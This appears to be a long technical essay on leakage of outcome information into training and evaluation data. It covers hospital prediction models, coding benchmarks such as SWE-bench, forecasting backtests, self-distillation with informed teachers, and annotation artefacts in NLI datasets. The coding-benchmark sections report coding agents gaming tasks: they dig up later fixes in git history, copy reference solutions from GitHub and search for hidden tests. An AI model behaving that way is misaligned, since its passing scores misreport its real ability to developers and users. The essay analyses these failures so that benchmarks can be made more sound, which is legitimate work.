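The serious error is in the 08:00 snapshot, which includes a result nobody had yet. At 09:00, the model gets a slightly different number from the one on the doctor's screen, which will rarely matter. If the archive instead dates the value by its last change, at 09:30, the 09:00 snapshot omits a count that staff could already see, which loses information but doesn't leak any.

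Albu and colleagues recommend using the collection time for the target, because the count describes the patient's blood when the nurse drew it. If the definition of the infection includes a count above 12 and the patient meets the other criteria, the infection began by 07:40, even though the model must not use the count until 08:10.

The two rules together create an awkward case for a prediction at 08:00. By the definition, the man is already infected, but nobody could have known that at 08:00, and the live model would give him a score. Dropping him from a study of future infections because he was already infected would use a later result to choose the patients. It is better to keep him and report the model's results for such patients separately.

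### Entries without a reliable time

Staff don't always record events when they happen. In one of Albu and colleagues' examples, a nurse completes a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software dates it 08:00, the scheduled time. A snapshot for 09:00 would therefore include a task the nurse had not yet done. A large share of timestamps on the exact hour is a warning sign of this problem. If the entries are still useful, researchers can date them at the end of the nurse's shift.

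Researchers can be just as cautious with entries that have no recorded time, placing diagnostic codes at the end of the admission and drug orders at the end of the day. If nearly all of a hospital's drug orders arrive before noon, timing them at 12:00 loses less information, but a few orders will appear in the dataset earlier than they arrived.

Another option is to assume a fixed delay before each result becomes available. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) describes models that estimate the current blood values of intensive care patients. The models may not use any blood gas or metabolic panel value from the current or previous hour, because those results might not be back yet. A live system can easily follow this rule, but the rule also discards results that came back quickly. The delay has to suit the test, since a positive blood culture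 often takes more than a day.

Some fields hold only their latest value. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (2022) removed details such as marital status for this reason. A patient recorded as divorced may still have been married when the crisis began.

Albu and colleagues advise against correcting errors by hand if the live system can't make the same corrections, because the model would train on better data than it will receive in use. They cite an estimate that extracting and preparing hospital data can take an entire team up to three months, which may explain why researchers are tempted to delete a few suspicious columns instead.

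### Hiding words in clinical notes

Notes are harder to clean than tables because a note written before a decision can already contain the plan. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the words that reveal the plan. Their models predict who will go home the next day, as in their companion study on discharge after spine surgery.

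The team chose the words to hide as in the companion study, using SHAP values and a list of discharge terms. It then trained four simpler models on the remaining text together with 627 other features from the patients' records. "Recall" below is the share of next-day discharges that a model identified at a threshold of 50%:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Recall before | Recall after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
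|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.93 | 71% | 9% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 67% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.91 | 78% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.91 | 82% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

After masking, three of the four models identified no next-day discharges. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' predictions are conservative. They think the models still rank patients well and have better-calibrated probabilities, but that a hospital would need a lower threshold for predicting discharge to use them.

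The published numbers don't support that interpretation, because the share of patients who went home the next day is different before and after masking. Before masking, 70 of the 313 patients in the validation set (22%) went home the next day. After masking, three models predicted that everyone would stay and were right for 96% of patients, so only about 4% went home. Hiding words in a note can't change when a patient left hospital, so the two sets of results must come from different patients or different labels, or contain an error.

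A lower prevalence automatically improves the Brier score. If a share *p* of patients go home and a model assigns every patient that probability, its Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.17 when *p* is 22% and 0.04 when *p* is 4%. LightGBM's score is about half of this in both cases, so its fall from 0.09 to 0.02 isn't evidence of better calibration. The lower prevalence could also explain much of the drop in recall, since even a good model seldom assigns a probability above 50% when only 4% of patients go home.

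Another result in the study makes it unlikely that the missing words caused the collapse. A LightGBM model that used no notes identified 62% of next-day discharges. The combined model still had structured data after masking, so losing some words from the notes should not have reduced its recall to zero. According to the study's methods, the notes for the "before" models had already gone through a rule-based filter for discharge terms, so the second mask had even less to remove.

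The logistic regression row can't come from the validation set. A precision of 0.69 (the share of flagged patients who did go home) requires at least 13 flagged patients, 9 of them flagged correctly. If those 9 are 9% of the next-day discharges, there were about 100 such discharges. The model missed about 90 of them, and they make up only 4% of the patients it predicted would stay. Even allowing for rounding, these figures require at least 1,900 patients, but the validation set has 313.

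The study gives its cohort as 1,251 patients, but its training, validation and test sets contain 1,251, 313 and 392, which add up to 1,956. The companion study also has 1,956 patients, so the study probably reported the size of its training set as that of the whole cohort by mistake. The error is harmless and doesn't explain the change in prevalence.

The study's comparison of language models that used only the notes looks more plausible. Masking reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85 and recall from 68% to 57%, but improved the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.07. If both models were tested on the same patients, masking reduced performance somewhat, but the model still worked. The model without notes had a higher AUROC than either, at 0.95, so a hospital with similar data might do best to leave the notes out.

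Masking also can't repair a fault in how the researchers selected the notes. As in the companion study, the cut-off for each patient's notes depended on the discharge date, which is the outcome. Using the same cut-off for everyone, such as midnight after the operation, would fix this. The team could then test the masking itself by comparing the models on the same patients, with a control that hides an equal number of neutral words.

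### Keeping the information that deletion would lose

Even when deleting a decision trace removes the leak, it often removes real information too. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes a model that sorts steam traps, the valves that drain water from steam pipes, into six states that engineers had defined by rules. The team removed the fields closest to those rules, leaving 108 features, and then removed 27 more that might be proxies for the label. The macro F1 score fell substantially.

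Those 27 features may have described the physical condition of the traps or helped the model copy the rules. The study concludes that only independent labels could show which. Researchers who delete hospital orders face the same uncertainty, but they have several alternatives to deletion.

In the earlier worked example, a physical sign and a test order together gave an AUROC of 0.92, while the sign alone gave 0.70. The sign also gives 0.70 among the 125 patients with an order, so the higher figure comes from ranking patients for whom doctors had ordered the test above the others. Two separate models could be built, one that uses the sign to warn about patients nobody suspects yet, and another that uses the sign and the order to rank those already under suspicion.

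For a patient with the sign, switching between the models raises the estimated risk from 25% before anyone has considered a test to 84% once a doctor orders one, although nothing about the patient has changed. If the screen doesn't show that the increase comes from the order, the doctor may mistake it for independent confirmation of her own suspicion.

**Changing the target.** For models that predict death, Albu and colleagues suggest making contact with palliative care part of the outcome, along with death. The model must then make its prediction before that contact and can't use it as an input. But the target now includes a decision, so a hospital that involves palliative care earlier will appear to have earlier outcomes.

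**New labels from independent review.** Specialists can read the records and decide who had the disease. Requiring several specialists to agree reduces errors but takes more work. Albu and colleagues add that a hospital checking the model a year after launch would need the same experts to repeat the procedure, which is rarely feasible. As a compromise, developers can train on the existing labels and have experts review only a random sample for testing, including patients whom nobody examined for the disease.

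If even that is too expensive, researchers can vary the label's definition. The 2026 review *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends this when local habits, such as starting antibiotics, partly determine the label. If a sepsis model's score falls sharply when antibiotics are removed from the definition, the original score may have depended on doctors' habits. A small change is reassuring, though both definitions may still depend on who got a blood test.

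Developers can sometimes keep a model as it is if they claim less for it. For example, they can offer a model that relies on blood culture orders as a way to rank suspected cases, not as an early warning. They then have to test it only on suspected cases, because its AUROC for the whole ward is weak evidence of how well it ranks them.

### What to report about timing

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, has a module on leakage. The module covers whether training and test data are separate and whether each input is legitimate. Its examples of illegitimate inputs include the blood pressure drugs in the Maine hypertension model and the antibiotics in the first Epic Sepsis Model.

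TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, is specific to medicine. Ramadan and colleagues, who followed it in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, also recommend that articles include a short "variable availability statement", which gives the source and assumed timing of each type of input and explains how these fit the intended use. For the infection model that runs at 06:00, it could look like this:

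| Type of data | Source | Rule for a prediction at 06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Nurses' entries | Stored by 06:00, whatever the time of measurement |
| Laboratory values | Laboratory system | Result visible by 06:00, in the version visible then |
| Test orders | Doctors' orders | Excluded, because the model is for unsuspected cases |
| Diagnostic codes | Billing system | Earlier admissions only, if final by 06:00 |
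| Target | Review by two specialists | Infection that began after 06:00, dated by sample collection |

The row for the target goes beyond their proposal, but without it a reader can't tell whether the label depends on the same orders that the developers excluded from the inputs.

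## Answers that reach a language model through its training inputs

Developers also train language models on finished cases. They give a model a software bug that someone has since fixed, a question about an event that has since happened, or a maths problem with a known answer, and reward it for reaching the right result. The terms from the hospital examples carry over:

| Hospital model | Coding task | Forecasting task | Reasoning task |
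|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's record | The bug report and the code | The question and the search results | The problem |
| The outcome | A fix that passes the tests | What happened | The verified answer |
| The prediction time | Before anyone wrote the fix | The date of the forecast | When a user asks a new question |
| A leak | A later version of the code | A page edited after the event | Reasoning by someone who had seen the answer |

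The task prompt and the environment (the files, tools and search results that the model can use) correspond to the patient's record, and the verified answer corresponds to the outcome. A leak is any record in either of them of how somebody reached that answer. Using the answer to grade the model's attempt is not a leak, just as a hospital model has to learn from patients whose outcomes are known.

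### Coding tasks built from past fixes

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's programmers later dealt with. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets only the original issue text and the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers also use tasks of this form to train coding agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code.

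A task that includes the whole discussion under an issue can give the model the solution. For example, a user reports a crash, a maintainer replies that a comparison on line 40 should include equality, and another user posts the corrected line. The set-up that OpenAI describes leaves out later replies, but the original report may also suggest a fix. That suggestion isn't information from the future, since a programmer who picked up the issue would have seen it too. However, including it means the task tests whether the model can copy a fix rather than find one.

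*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-Bench+, an early analysis of this problem from 2024, for the finding that some patches pass because the issue text already contains the solution, and others because the tests are too weak.

### Fixes left in the project's history

Git, which stores these projects, keeps every version of the code. Resetting a copy to the version before a fix changes the visible files, but later versions can remain in the copy's database, where a single command lists them. In September 2025, a user reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could find the fixes this way. The benchmark's maintainers had already tried to remove the later history, and after the report they fixed the problem. According to Dan and colleagues, the same fault was later found in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

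Later project history also exposed fixes in SWE-bench-Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench for other programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code for building its tasks removed this history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Agents could use an identifier from the task description to find the fix. Eight models attempted the 300 tasks before and after the later history was removed, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. If the removal had made no difference, chance alone would probably have raised some of the eight scores.

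Those models found the history on their own, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested how much models could gain from a prompt that pointed them to it. The prompt told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it, and to search all versions for each name in the task description. The pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 8% for Qwen3.5 27B, 17% for Qwen3.6 27B and 21% for Qwen3-Coder Next. All four models scored lower when the study removed the later history. Some of the gain from the prompt may be legitimate, because earlier versions of a file can help a programmer understand it.

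An agent with internet access can copy a solution without using the local history. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds, so counting copied solutions would overstate the effect of copying on its score. Some of the 114 failures may also be due to chance, since an agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every run. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark that gives an idea of how large this random variation is. With leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

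All of these figures come from tests of finished models. Training on such tasks could do more lasting harm. In a made-up example, an agent searches the later history in 10% of its attempts and passes 90% of those. In the rest it debugs the code and passes 30%, so its average pass rate is 36%. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns an above-average reward more likely. Searching the history is 54 points above the average and debugging is 6 points below it, so training favours searching. When a user then reports a new bug, there is no later history to search, and the agent has had less practice at debugging.

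### Which parts of the history are fair to use

The simplest remedy is to delete everything after the prediction time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that removes all history after the original issue and blocks network access. The earlier history is worth keeping because programmers legitimately use it to find out when a bug first appeared.

*SWE-Time* (2026) is a benchmark built around that use. In one type of task, the agent gets a report that something has stopped working and has to find the change that broke it. The answer comes from what the project's programmers worked out later. The agent works in a separate copy of the project whose history ends at a cut-off chosen for that case, the software equivalent of an as-of snapshot. It may inspect, build and test any version before the cut-off.

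Developers also need to check what an agent did after it has finished. *FrogNano* (2026), a study on training a small coding agent, has rules for telling a harmless look at the past from a leak:

| What the agent retrieved | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The current version of a file | Not a leak, since it reveals nothing hidden |
| A comparison of two releases no later than the starting version | Legitimate |
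| A change listed in the ordinary history of the starting version | Legitimate |
| A change dated before the starting version | Legitimate |
| A later change that cites the same issue and edits the same files as the fix | A leak |

The rules treat the date as the strongest single sign, but it can mislead for the same reason as in a hospital. A programmer may write a fix on Monday in a private branch and add it to the project on Friday. If the task starts from Wednesday's version, the fix has an earlier date but was not yet part of the project. Checking whether the starting version's history includes the fix avoids this mistake. The rules also cover agents that search for the hidden test by its issue number. The search never succeeds because the test isn't there yet, so it is evidence of the agent's intent, not of a leak.

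### Faulty tests and memorised fixes

When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found two other faults that can distort the same scores without any leak in the inputs. The benchmark is a set of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for quality in 2024. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

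OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the share may be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

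The audit also found that models had memorised some of the fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given little more than its identifier. These responses show that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but not how much this raised their scores.

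Remembering a project from training helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. A better programmer with no memory of the project would probably have failed.

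The three faults need different remedies:

| Fault | Where the answer is | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked solution | In the task's text, files or network | Raises it | Cut the history, close the network, rewrite the text |
| Faulty test | Nowhere | Lowers it, or raises it if the test is too weak | Repair or drop the task |
| Memorised fix | In the model's weights | Raises it | Use new or private tasks |

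OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Dan and colleagues reviewed SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or dropped 480 of its 731 tasks. Only 22 of the 480 had descriptions that gave away the solution or details of the tests. One description named the exact block of code to change, and the replacement description states only how the program should behave. Most of the other faults were in the tests or the grading software. The count of 22 excludes problems with the later history and the open network, which Dan and colleagues fixed for every task.

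They found these 22 partly by using a language model to compare each description with its solution. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags were for a leaked solution, more than for any other fault. A detailed description can look like a leak when it only states what the tests require, so a person had to tell the two apart.

With the leaks closed and the tests repaired, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The best current models evidently don't need access to the fix to pass. They may still have memorized it in training, because the fixes were public before these models existed. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent this.

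### Forecasting tasks built from resolved questions

Researchers usually test whether a model can predict events by *backtesting*, which avoids having to wait for the outcomes. They pick a past date, ask about something that has happened since, and limit the model to information from before that date. Developers can also train a model on these questions.

The outcome can leak through the search engine. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why date limits on searches are unreliable. Site owners update pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry new comments and sidebars, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page supposedly from January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel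 committee didn't announce until October.

The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every article in the results is old, a present-day search engine chose them, much as a court chooses which true facts to include in a judgment. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events influenced the ranking, but nobody can see what the same search would have returned in 2018.

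A filter that discards articles with obvious later information helps only partly. It misses some, and it also removes updated pages whose original versions would have misled the forecaster. It is safer to search only sources with reliable dates, or to keep dated copies of the web and search those. Avoiding ranking bias also requires an older or simpler search program, which may find less. A team could measure the whole effect with a comparison like the silent hospital trial. They would save a model's search results on the day of each forecast, repeat the searches a year later with a date limit, and compare the accuracy of forecasts from the two sets. Paleka and colleagues collected examples but did not estimate how much accuracy such leaks add.

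### Outcomes revealed by the choice of questions

A question can give away its answer because a backtest includes only questions that have resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher can grade the question in 2025, the answer must be no.

The selective-labels problem also arises when a dataset includes only forecasting questions that have resolved. Suppose a website has 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", and five of the events occur in the first year. Only those five questions have resolved, so a dataset built at the end of the year contains five cases with the answer "yes" and none with "no". A model trained on it would learn to answer "yes" to any question with a distant deadline, although 95 of the 100 events haven't happened.

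In a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in one by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons. The effect on a score can be small. At those minimum shares, if a forecaster would otherwise have had a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions, answering them perfectly would improve its overall score by 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

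Questions written from later news reports have a bigger problem, because journalists mostly report what happened and rarely what didn't. A dataset by Dai and colleagues includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought of that question beforehand. Simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on the dataset by using shortcuts in the questions. Dai and colleagues had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but that did not remove the shortcuts.

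Some questions also come with human forecasts, because prediction markets publish the odds their users give to an event, often for years before it resolves. Like the blood culture order at 07:30, these odds are available before the prediction is made. A model can fairly use them if its purpose is to forecast as well as possible. But if it copies the market's odds, a finding that it "matches human forecasters" is circular. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the odds openly and measuring how much the models improve on them.

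Training on resolved questions also lets the answer to one question reveal the answer to another. A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primary of the winner's party. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model always trains with knowledge of what has just happened and gets no practice at predicting far ahead. Paleka and colleagues know of no full solution, and they say they have no proof that any of these faults would lower the published scores of forecasting systems.

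### Forecasts from memory

A model may also have learned an outcome during its earlier training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters, and distinguishes it from feature leakage, which comes through the inputs. Rebuilding the inputs as they stood on the day of the prediction removes only feature leakage.

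*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) measures memory in models that read central-bank statements. A model trained on text from 2022 may remember that inflation rose after a Federal Reserve statement of 2021, instead of inferring the rise from the statement. The study gives models only a date and asks about the outcome, so a correct answer can't come from the statement. It also compares versions of one model with successive training cut-offs, to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training data could have included.

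Economic data limit what such tests can show. If inflation rises in every quarter of a year, a model that remembers only the general trend would get all four right. The study concludes that outcomes within a single year vary too little to show whether a model remembers individual quarters. Scoring against chance has a similar weakness, since a model with no memory of the outcome can still beat chance with an informed guess. The 2026 survey found no large-scale audit that applied such checks to models' reported success on standard archives.

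### Reasoning written by a model that has seen the answer

Hindsight can enter a training example through its reasoning. Developers often train a model on worked solutions, which they can get cheaply by having the model write its own. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method, STaR, in 2022. The model attempts each problem, and the developers keep the attempts that reach the right answer. If the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it, a step called *rationalisation*. The developers then remove the hint and train the model on the reasoning as if the model had written it without help.

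Suppose a problem asks for the smallest whole number that meets some condition, and the hint is 6. The model may write "Try *n* = 6", check that it works, and stop. Every line is true, but the hint is the only reason for trying 6. A model trained on many such examples learns to name a number early and confirm it. On a new problem it has no hint, so the number it names is a guess. Similarly, a writer who builds a medical vignette from the diagnosis already knows the answer when choosing which details to include.

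Keeping only unaided attempts avoids this, because the model writes each line without knowing the answer, which is used only to grade the finished attempt. However, lucky guesses also pass. If a model solves 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it gets another 20% right by luck, so half of the attempts that pass the filter are lucky guesses. Hard problems that the model never solves also contribute nothing, which is why rationalisation is attractive.

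More recent methods give the hint to a teacher model. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model acts as the teacher. The teacher also receives a worked solution. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The worked solution is *privileged information*, which is available during training but not when people use the model.

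### What a student can learn from an informed teacher

Let *x* be the problem, *a* the answer that the teacher sees, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) the probability that the teacher writes the text *y*. The student sees only *x*, and writes *y* with probability *q*(*y* | *x*). A common training objective is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly *q* fits the teacher:

L(*q*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) KL(*p*(· | *x*, *a*) ‖ *q*(· | *x*)).

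Define the average teacher as

*p̄*(*y* | *x*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*).

Since log(*p*/*q*) = log(*p*/*p̄*) + log(*p̄*/*q*), the objective splits into two parts:

L(*q*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) KL(*p*(· | *x*, *a*) ‖ *p̄*(· | *x*)) + KL(*p̄*(· | *x*) ‖ *q*(· | *x*)).

The last term is zero exactly when *q* = *p̄*, so the student's best fit is the average of the teachers. The sum over *a* doesn't depend on the student, so training can't reduce it. It equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's text and the hidden answer, the same quantity that measures how much decision traces add to a patient's other data.

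Each maths problem has only one right answer, so a student of unlimited ability could work out *a* from *x* and match the teacher perfectly. For a real student, *x* stands for the information it can extract from the problem, and the average runs over problems it cannot distinguish, which may have different answers.

In a made-up example, a student can narrow the answer down to 3 or 7 but no further. Without training, it checks its work 60% of the time. A teacher that has seen the answer has little reason to check:

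| | Teacher that saw 3 | Teacher that saw 7 | Average teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposes 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| First proposes 7 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks its work | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The student learns not to check because both teachers share that habit, but it gets no better at choosing between 3 and 7 because the particular answer averages out. If a check raises the chance of a correct final answer from 50% to 80%, the student's accuracy falls from 68% before training to 53% afterwards, although its teachers were always right. The student picks up other shared habits in the same way. If teachers often write "as the solution shows", the student will refer to a solution it has never seen.

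Some methods minimise the reverse divergence, KL(*q* ‖ *p*). The best fit is then proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' distributions. It gives low probability to any text that even one teacher would almost never write, but it keeps habits that all the teachers share.

On-policy methods apply the same reasoning at each word, given what the student has written so far. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher may then teach the student nothing. In its example, the student writes a string of *T* zeros and ones and passes only if all the digits are identical. It picks each digit at random with equal probability, so it passes with probability 2^(1−*T*), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher sees the student's whole string in advance and recommends its last digit at every position, so a string written by the teacher would always pass. But the student doesn't know its last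 digit while it writes the earlier ones. Averaged over what that digit might be, the teacher recommends zero and one equally often. The student already chooses them equally often, so training doesn't change its behavior.

The result depends on whose text the training uses. If the developers trained the student on the teacher's strings, half of the strings would be all zeros and half all ones. The student would learn to choose the first digit at random and repeat it, and it would always pass. The first digit of each teacher's string reveals the hidden digit. So an answer averages out only to the extent that the preceding text doesn't reveal it.

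### Experiments with informed teachers

The formula predicts that students will pick up an informed teacher's manner without learning what the teacher knows. Several results from 2026 fit this prediction. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which privileged information lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to a relative 17%, for example from 60% to 50%. The review attributes the drop to the teacher no longer hesitating when it knows the answer. It concludes that the problem is the kind of information the teacher gets, not self-distillation itself.

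*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites two groups that looked for the cause of the decline. One traced it to the student no longer expressing doubt, which happened when the teacher had rich information. The other attributed it to the student not having the problem's own solution at test time, which leaves the student with an average of its teachers.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared teachers that saw the full solution, the correct final answer alone, or a different problem with its solution. Averaged over five model settings, students did better when the teacher saw the unrelated solution than when it saw only the correct answer. The unrelated solution contains no information about the problem at hand, so any benefit must come from how it changes the teacher's writing. A full solution may prompt the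 teacher to work carefully, while a bare answer may lead it to jump to that answer.

These experiments support the prediction about manner better than the specific claim that students skip checks. A lower score could have other causes, such as a poorly chosen training setting. A direct test would measure how often the original model, the informed teacher and the trained student check their work. If skipped checks explain the lower score, the student's rate should move towards the teacher's, and training the student to resume checking should restore most of its score.

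### Choosing what the teacher sees

*One Symptom, Three Levers* explains that the earliest theory of privileged information, from 2009, used the extra information only to identify which training examples were difficult. The student wasn't trained to imitate an informed teacher. A hospital could use discharge codes this way, giving less weight to unclear cases without teaching a model to reproduce the codes.

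Robotics researchers have also studied this. If a teacher acts on something that the robot can't sense, the robot learns an average of the teacher's actions, which can be bad in every situation. For example, a teacher that knows an obstacle's position may steer left in half the cases and right in the other half, and a robot that averages the two drives straight into the obstacle. The teacher's extra information is useful if the robot can infer it from what it does sense. For language models, this favours hints that point to something already in the problem. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists the kinds of hint that researchers have tried, including visual cues that the student model could find in the image.

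Another approach is to show the teacher less of the reference solution. ATESD, a method the same study describes, learns how much of the solution's opening to reveal. But it still gives the teacher the final answer, so the teacher may still not check its work.

Some researchers replace the verified answer with the one the model reaches most often over many attempts. The student can then usually reproduce the teacher's information, so little of it is lost to averaging. But if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the teacher's confident predictions will pass that mistake on to the student.

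## Reward models and detectors that learn how the labels were made

When a task has no answer that a program can check, developers often train a *reward model* on human or automated judgements to score another model's outputs. They also train detectors to recognise lies and sabotage. Both kinds of model can learn the habits of whoever produced their labels, much as a hospital model trained on billing codes learns how coders work.

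### Sentences written to fit a label

The clearest precedent comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a large 2015 dataset for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption (the *premise*) and asked them to write three new sentences (the *hypotheses*) to fit labels fixed in advance: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction).

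Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. They also tested MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources:

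| Test set | Always the most common label | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier succeeded because the workers took shortcuts. A worker could quickly contradict a caption by writing "nobody", or by saying that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For an entailment, a worker could replace "dog" with "animal" or delete words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a detail. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example rewrote a description of two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

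Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artefacts*. They are decision traces in the hypothesis, left by a worker who already knew the label.

To measure how far full models relied on them, the team divided the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap somewhat exaggerates the reliance, because the hard set also includes mislabelled and ambiguous examples, which are difficult for any model. The model had also learned something about how the two sentences relate, since 72.7% is far above chance for three labels.

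### What later datasets changed

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the word "no" appears in 90 contradictions and 10 other sentences. A classifier learns that "no" means contradiction, gets the 90 right, and the researchers delete them. In the remaining data, "no" never appears in a contradiction, so it is an equally good clue that a sentence isn't one. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this effect and add that models can learn real facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

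*HypoNLI* (2020) mentions two changes to data collection. In adversarial filtering, researchers discard examples that a classifier solves too easily, and in multi-round annotation, workers write new examples in several rounds to defeat successive models. Both make a dataset slower and more expensive to build.

Researchers can also keep the data and change the training. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) proposes rewarding a model for recovering the premise *P* from the hypothesis *H* and the label *y*. By Bayes' rule,

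log p(*P* | *H*, *y*) = log p(*y* | *P*, *H*) + log p(*P* | *H*) − log p(*y* | *H*).

The method treats the middle term as a constant. Suppose 80% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. A model that ignores the premise and predicts a contradiction with 80% confidence scores log 0.80 − log 0.80 = 0, so the clue adds nothing to its score. If it uses the premise and correctly raises its confidence to 96%, it scores log 0.96 − log 0.80 = log 1.2, or about 0.18. In practice, a second classifier estimates the last term from the hypothesis alone, and training adjusts the part of the model that processes hypotheses to make that classifier fail.

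Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the artefacts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers. A neural classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labelled 72% of the human sentences, 86% of Mistral's, 91% of Llama's and 96% of GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them.

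The labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's examples by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels. A classifier trained on the human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on other human ones, which suggests that GPT-4 used the same shortcuts more consistently.

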